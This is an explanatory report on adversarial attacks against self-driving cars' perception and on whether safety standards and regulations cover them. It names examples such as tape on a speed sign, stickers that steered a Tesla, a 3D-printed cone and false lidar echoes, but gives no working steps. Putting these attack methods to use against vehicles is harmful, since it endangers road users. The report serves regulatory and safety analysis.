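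The calculation also assumes that future miles will resemble past ones. That roughly holds for weather and traffic, but an attacker chooses the place and time, and can start using a method the day after someone publishes it. If nobody attacked the fleet during its 100 million miles, the record contains no information about what an attack would do.

The rule of three is more useful if a company counts approaches to altered signs instead of miles. If the car handles all k approaches correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/k, so getting below 1% takes about 300 approaches. For small k, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), so three approaches without an error are still compatible with a failure rate of 63%. Even 300 correct approaches to a sign with one pattern are little evidence about another pattern.

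### A missed stop sign in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a broad claim, such as "this car will not hit anyone because it missed a stop sign", and divides it into smaller claims that a company can test. For an altered stop sign, the chance of a collision on one approach is

P(altered) × P(missed) × P(no other cue) × P(road user in the way),

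where each probability assumes that the previous steps have already happened. The other cues include a map and the markings on the road. The last step means that someone is crossing and the car detects them too late to stop.

The numbers in this table are invented. The first column describes occasional vandalism, and the second describes an attacker who has prepared for a particular fleet and junction.

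| Step | Occasional vandalism | Prepared attack | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has altered the sign | 1 in 10 million | Certain | Reports from road authorities and the fleet |
| The car misses the sign | 10% | 90% | Track tests with altered signs |
| No other cue makes it stop | 5% | 50% | Tests with the sign missing, map records |
| A road user is in the way | 2% | 20% | Traffic counts, braking tests |
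| **Collision, per approach** | **1 in 100 billion** | **9%** | |

If 4,000 cars each pass 100 stop signs a day, the figures in the first column give one collision about every 700 years. This estimate depends heavily on the figure of 1 in 10 million, for which there is no good evidence. If altered signs were a thousand times more common, there would be a collision about every eight months.

The second column shows what happens when someone attacks a car, regardless of how often attacks occur. If each approach has a 9% chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision among ten cars is 61%. The company can't do much about the attacker, but it can improve the other three figures. Mapping the sign, for example, would help with the third, unless the attacker chooses a temporary sign.

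The 10% in the first column could also mean that each altered sign fools one passing car in ten, depending on the light and the angle, or that one altered sign in ten fools every passing car, because they all run the same software. The average is the same, but in the second case a vandal who alters ten signs has a 65% chance of making at least one that fools the whole fleet. A safety case that treats the cars' errors as independent would miss this, a mistake similar to treating camera and lidar errors as independent.

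### Do altered signs fall between the standards?

A common and partly correct criticism is that neither car safety standards, which deal with parts that fail, nor security standards, which deal with intruders, cover a sticker on a sign.

ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed memory chip in a camera. It doesn't cover a car misreading a stickered sign, because the car's camera and computer are working as designed.

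ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, because a function isn't good enough for the situation. A detector that can't cope with low sun has what the standard calls a functional insufficiency, and the low sun is the triggering condition that exposes it. A misread sign fits this description well, but the 2022 edition excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope. A detector that misses a sign covered in ordinary graffiti clearly falls under ISO 21448, but if a researcher designed similar marks to fool the detector, a company could argue that the case belongs to its security team, even though the car fails in the same way.

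The security team would probably use ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering. Under this standard, a manufacturer identifies what needs protecting, describes how someone could attack it, and rates each attack by its possible harm and feasibility. The team could reasonably treat the car's list of detected signs as something to protect, and an altered sign as an attack on it. But the standard focuses on the vehicle's own electronics and their interfaces, so a team could also overlook this kind of attack.

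The feasibility rating can also be wrong. One method in the standard gives attacks over a network the highest rating and attacks that need physical access the lowest. A sticker on a sign needs no access to the car, so it doesn't fit this scale. Another method considers the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and opportunity that an attack requires. This works better because it would rate the 3D-printed cone as difficult and McAfee's strip of black tape as easy.

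Some newer documents are more relevant to these attacks. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the approach of the first two standards to AI in vehicles, including errors caused by training data or the model itself. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on demonstrating the safety of automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, it also outlines cybersecurity considerations but exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it was published.

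UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. It gives developers long lists of hazards and pitfalls to consider, and they have to justify any they leave out. It also requires a security plan but leaves most of the detail to other standards.

A company that applies these standards together can therefore cover altered signs, but its safety and security engineers may each leave the problem to the other team. A safety case can prevent this if its main claim is about what the car does at the junction, since that claim has to hold whether the sign is dirty, vandalised or carefully altered.

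### Cybersecurity approval under UN Regulation 155

Standards are mostly voluntary, but new vehicles must meet UN Regulation 155 to be approved in the EU and other places that apply it. The regulation applies to any car with at least one electronic control unit (ECU), a small computer that runs some part of the vehicle, so it covers cars with driver assistance as well as driverless ones.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Read literally, this leaves out a sticker, which doesn't threaten any component. But an annex lists threats that every manufacturer has to consider, and a few of them come close to the attacks in the experiments:

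| Threat in the annex | Closest attack | Listed mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | False lidar echoes, laser aimed at a camera | Security controls on systems with remote access |
| Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Same | Preventing and detecting unauthorised access |
| Accepting information from an untrusted source | Altered sign or written command | Verifying the authenticity of messages |

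The first two entries seem to cover lidar spoofing, although the example for the second is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. They fit altered signs less well, because the camera records the sign accurately and the network misclassifies it. The third entry describes the problem posed by a roadside poster quite well, but it is listed among threats to communication channels.

The listed mitigations are a poor fit for all these attacks. An attacker who shines a laser into a lidar doesn't need access to the car's computers, and a road sign has no digital signature that a car could verify. The most relevant advice in the annex is that comparing data from different sources could help against manipulated sensor data. It appears beside the threat of people evading monitoring systems, for example by tampering with a record of their driving.

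Manufacturers also have to assess "any other relevant risk" beyond those in the annex, and if a listed mitigation isn't sufficient, they have to find another. They have to keep the risk assessment up to date and watch for new threats. Researchers have published attacks on traffic sign recognition since 2017, so a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have known about them.

The main difference is in enforcement. An authority must refuse approval if a manufacturer hasn't considered every threat in the annex, but for an altered sign it would first have to decide that the risk was relevant. It also tests only a sample of the security measures, focusing on risks that the manufacturer's own assessment rated as high. A manufacturer that rated altered signs as low risk might therefore never have to demonstrate how its car responds to them.

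### The new UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle standards voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems. They will apply to systems that drive without constant human supervision, from level 3 upwards. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers will have to use a safety case to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

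The rules exist in two versions under two international agreements. Under the older agreement, from 1958, countries accept each other's approvals. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of its 62 parties voted, all in favour. This agreement's version, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

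The US, Canada and China voted for the other version, under a 1998 agreement that doesn't include mutual recognition. Each country then decides how much of that version to put into national law.

Both versions depend less on fixed tests than on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring after the cars are on the road, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach has advantages against attacks because a fixed test with one stickered sign would soon be out of date, and manufacturers could train their networks to pass it. But whether attacks are addressed depends on whether the manufacturer includes them in its safety case and whether the auditor notices if it doesn't.

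How much these attacks count against a car also depends on how its driving is compared with a human's. Most altered signs are designed to stay readable to people, so a careful human driver would usually stop. A car that runs a stickered stop sign therefore fails if the manufacturer has to match the human in each kind of situation, but rare attacks will hardly affect the result if it can compare overall crash rates. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose and explain their own approach, without presuming that any one is better.

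The car security company AUTOCRYPT writes in *The UN GTR for ADS* that the UN rules require systems to prevent reasonably foreseeable and preventable deaths and injuries. An altered stop sign is foreseeable in the sense that engineers know about it, even if it is unlikely on any given day. Whether a crash is preventable is harder to settle, because the available defences stop only some attacks.

AUTOCRYPT describes the new rules' cybersecurity requirements as consistent with Regulation 155, so they may share its ambiguity about signs. This could still change, because the UN group responsible for vehicle cybersecurity had a review of those requirements on its September 2026 agenda, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

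Reporting rules have a similar emphasis. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposal for the accompanying guidance would require companies to report any cybersecurity threat they identify to a safety-relevant electronic control unit (ECU). The earlier wording covered only compromised ECUs. Even under the broader wording, a company could decide that a roadside poster doesn't threaten an ECU.

### EU approval of driverless vehicles

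The EU has had its own approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. They cover vehicles that work in a defined area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking. Under a small-series scheme, a company can register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting this limit, starting with valet parking, where the top speed is 30 km/h.

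The 2022 rules come closer to covering altered signs than Regulation 155 does. They define operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from several causes that don't involve a fault, and give false and missed detections as an example. The vehicle must detect and respond to traffic signs and obstacles, and obey the traffic rules of the country. These requirements apply regardless of why a detection failed, so a car that drives through a stop sign breaks them whether it missed the sign because of mud or an optimised sticker.

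The definition also includes reasonably foreseeable misuse by other road users, but this part is less helpful because a person who alters a sign isn't obviously a road user, and sabotage may not count as misuse. The performance requirements mention cybersecurity only briefly, to require protection from unauthorised access under Regulation 155.

Manufacturers are supposed to choose test scenarios that cover reasonably foreseeable values, not just those already recorded in databases. This weakens the argument that a company can ignore altered signs because nobody has recorded a crash caused by one. But the scenarios have to be foreseeable within the conditions the company designed the car for, and the rules don't specify how much effort an attack can take and still count as foreseeable.

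### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is much more explicit. It requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and secure, and it lists adversarial examples among the threats that developers have to address where appropriate. The article doesn't apply directly to cars, but if it did, it would cover most of the attacks on neural networks in the experiments.

The EU AI Act doesn't directly require vehicles to resist adversarial examples, because Article 2 leaves vehicles to the EU's existing approval laws. The Act requires the Commission to take its requirements into account when writing new vehicle rules about AI safety components. This instruction was added to Article 11 of the EU's general vehicle safety regulation, the basis for both the 2022 rules for driverless vehicles and their 2026 amendment. Future versions of those rules could therefore require vehicles to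 resist adversarial examples.

The introductory part of the March 2026 amendment doesn't mention the AI Act. The omission isn't strong evidence of what the Commission will do, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems didn't yet apply. The Act affects the Commission's future rules, but for now it gives a regulator no direct way to reject a car that misreads altered signs.

### Federal and state rules in the United States

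US manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of getting approval before sale. The federal safety standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection, and many assume a human driver. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes a project that examined how 81 of these standards apply to unusual designs, such as cars with automated driving systems. Updating the standards would make it easier to sell a car without a steering wheel, but wouldn't create a test of how well the car reads signs.

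A stronger federal requirement could come from the UN rules. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for public comments in January and listed a valid safety case among the draft's requirements. The UN forum has since approved the text, and the US is expected to consider adopting all or part of it. The US can decline, but must explain why in writing.

NHTSA mainly acts after something has gone wrong. It can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall. Its inquiry into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses shows that it will examine driving behaviour as well as broken parts. A car that regularly misread signs with a strip of tape on them might therefore count as defective, no matter who put the tape there.

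NHTSA's voluntary *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles*, from 2022, is unusually direct about these attacks. It advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs, camera blinding, and the jamming and spoofing of lidar and radar.

US states decide whether and how driverless cars can operate on their roads. California's 2018 rules required companies to certify that their cars could detect and respond to cyberattacks, unauthorised intrusions and false control commands. An altered sign involves no intrusion, and any wrong command it causes comes from the car's own software, so a company could have met this requirement without testing its cars against altered signs.

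The table compares the main instruments.

| Instrument | Deception of sensors or perception | Legal force for cars |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Absent | Voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | Implied by missed detections, but cybersecurity threats are excluded | Voluntary |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Implied | Voluntary |
| UN Regulation 155 | Sensor interference named, altered signs implied | Binding where countries apply it |
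| EU driverless vehicle rules | Missed detections named | Binding |
| EU AI Act | Adversarial examples named | Indirect |
| NHTSA's 2022 guidance | Altered signs and false sensor signals named | Voluntary |

The two documents that most clearly name these attacks don't bind carmakers directly, and the binding rules leave much about them open to interpretation. A specific requirement to assess altered signs, projected images and false sensor signals would fix most of this, even if it didn't prescribe a particular defence.

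The new UN rules don't cover driver assistance. UN Regulation 171 does, and UNECE states in the introduction that drivers always remain responsible and must permanently monitor the road. The driver is therefore expected to notice if the car misreads an altered sign. That is reasonable when the error only puts a wrong number on the dashboard, but less so when the car brakes suddenly for a projected pedestrian, because the driver may have no time to react.

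### What the companies say

Tesla has responded to this kind of research by pointing to the driver's responsibility. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab put small stickers on a road and made a Tesla on Autopilot steer towards the opposite lane. Tesla replied that changes to the car's surroundings weren't a realistic concern, because the driver could override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so.

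That answer works only with an attentive driver, so it doesn't apply to a robotaxi. Tesla has been developing driverless taxis that rely mainly on cameras. A company developing such taxis needs evidence that the car itself will respond safely, or that a separate system will stop it.

Mobileye replied to McAfee that the altered speed limit sign would have fooled a person too. This is a fair defence if it is true, because the UN rules also compare the car with a human. But that comparison should include common sense, and most drivers would know that the 85 mph the camera read was wrong for an ordinary street.

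Waymo's public safety material has concentrated on more conventional security. In its 2017 safety report, Waymo said it had isolated the car's onboard maps and the computers controlling its movements from its wireless connections. This is important protection against someone taking over the car remotely, but it doesn't affect what the cameras capture. Waymo's maps and its combination of camera, lidar and radar should make several of the attacks harder, though the company hasn't published results for its cars against altered signs or false lidar echoes.

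Other companies have said less, and most of those that replied about the 3D-printed cone were still investigating. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences private, since an attacker could use them. But they could still let an independent laboratory run the tests and publish only the number of trials and failures.

### What has happened on real roads

People have interfered with robotaxis many times, almost always by simple means. In Chandler, Arizona, people threw rocks at Waymo's test vans and slashed their tyres. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Crowds set fire to Waymo cars in San Francisco in 2024 and Los Angeles in 2025.

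The cone on the bonnet is the closest of these to an attack on perception, but it didn't deceive the car. There was a real object in front of the sensors, and the software kept the car stationary in response. The protesters needed no knowledge of neural networks, and the worst effect was usually a blocked street.

Accidental misreadings are also well documented. Tesla drivers have filmed their cars mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign and the moon for a yellow traffic light. In 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, and recalled the software. These accidental collisions show how one weakness can affect several cars in a fleet in the same way.

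No crash on a public road appears to have been publicly attributed to an adversarial sign, a laser or false lidar echoes. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and May 2024 as background on the growing number of incidents, not as evidence of attacks.

The absence of known cases is some evidence that attacks are rare, since a successful one would attract a lot of attention, but it would be stronger evidence if investigators routinely checked for attacks. A sticker would probably still be on the sign after a crash, but a laser leaves nothing behind. A crash caused by either could look like an ordinary perception error.

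Recorded data may not show whether an attack took place. The EU's 2022 rules require a driverless vehicle to record events such as collisions and emergency manoeuvres, with the reason, time, position and software version. They don't require it to record camera images or lidar scans, which an investigator would need to identify an altered sign or a false echo. The list of events also doesn't include a missed stop sign that leads to neither a collision nor an emergency manoeuvre. Robotaxi companies usually keep far more data, but outsiders may not have access to it.

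### How likely are these attacks?

People who consider the threat remote point out that anyone who wants to cause a crash has easier ways to do it, such as removing a stop sign. A 1996 crash in Florida shows how dangerous that can be. Three teenagers died at a junction where the stop sign was down. A court later overturned the convictions of three people charged over the missing sign.

An optimised sticker requires more skill and often works less reliably. Wang and colleagues describe printed attacks as low-cost and highly deployable, yet 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, car and sign they tested had no effect. People who have attacked robotaxis seem to have wanted to protest, damage property or amuse themselves. Fire and traffic cones serve those purposes better than a pattern that might cause a crash, and only with certain car models in certain light.

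This strong argument about the present suggests that a regulator with limited time should worry more about ordinary perception errors than about attacks. But it assumes that attackers want to harm whoever happens to pass. Someone who wants to harm a particular company could prefer a method that affects only its cars and makes the result look like the company's mistake. Such a person would also be harder to catch, because other drivers could pass the altered sign safely without noticing anything.

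The other side mainly argues that these attacks scale. A thrown rock damages one car, but a pattern that fools one car in a fleet will probably fool the others that run the same software, and anyone can print a copy. The number of potential targets is also growing. The Korea Herald cites an International Energy Agency estimate of 8,000 robotaxis in the US and China in 2025, and a forecast of between 700,000 and 3 million worldwide by 2035. Camera-based sign recognition is already common in ordinary cars, and Wang and colleagues found direct evidence of it at 13 of the 15 best-selling US brands.

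Scale also helps the defender, because a company that notices the problem can tell its cars to avoid the junction, add the sign to its map or update the software across the fleet. A town has no comparable way to reach every human driver when a stop sign is stolen. The danger is therefore greatest between the first use of an attack method and the company's response. The length of that period depends on whether the company notices errors that don't end in a crash. For mapped signs, it should notice quickly from the discrepancies its cars report.

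The two views also concern different attacks. An attacker is unlikely to choose the 3D-printed cone, because it takes so much more work than cruder methods. The black tape on a speed limit sign cost almost nothing, and a stop sign shown on a digital billboard could affect every susceptible car that drove past. Cheap methods like these are the most likely to spread and the easiest for manufacturers to include in their tests.
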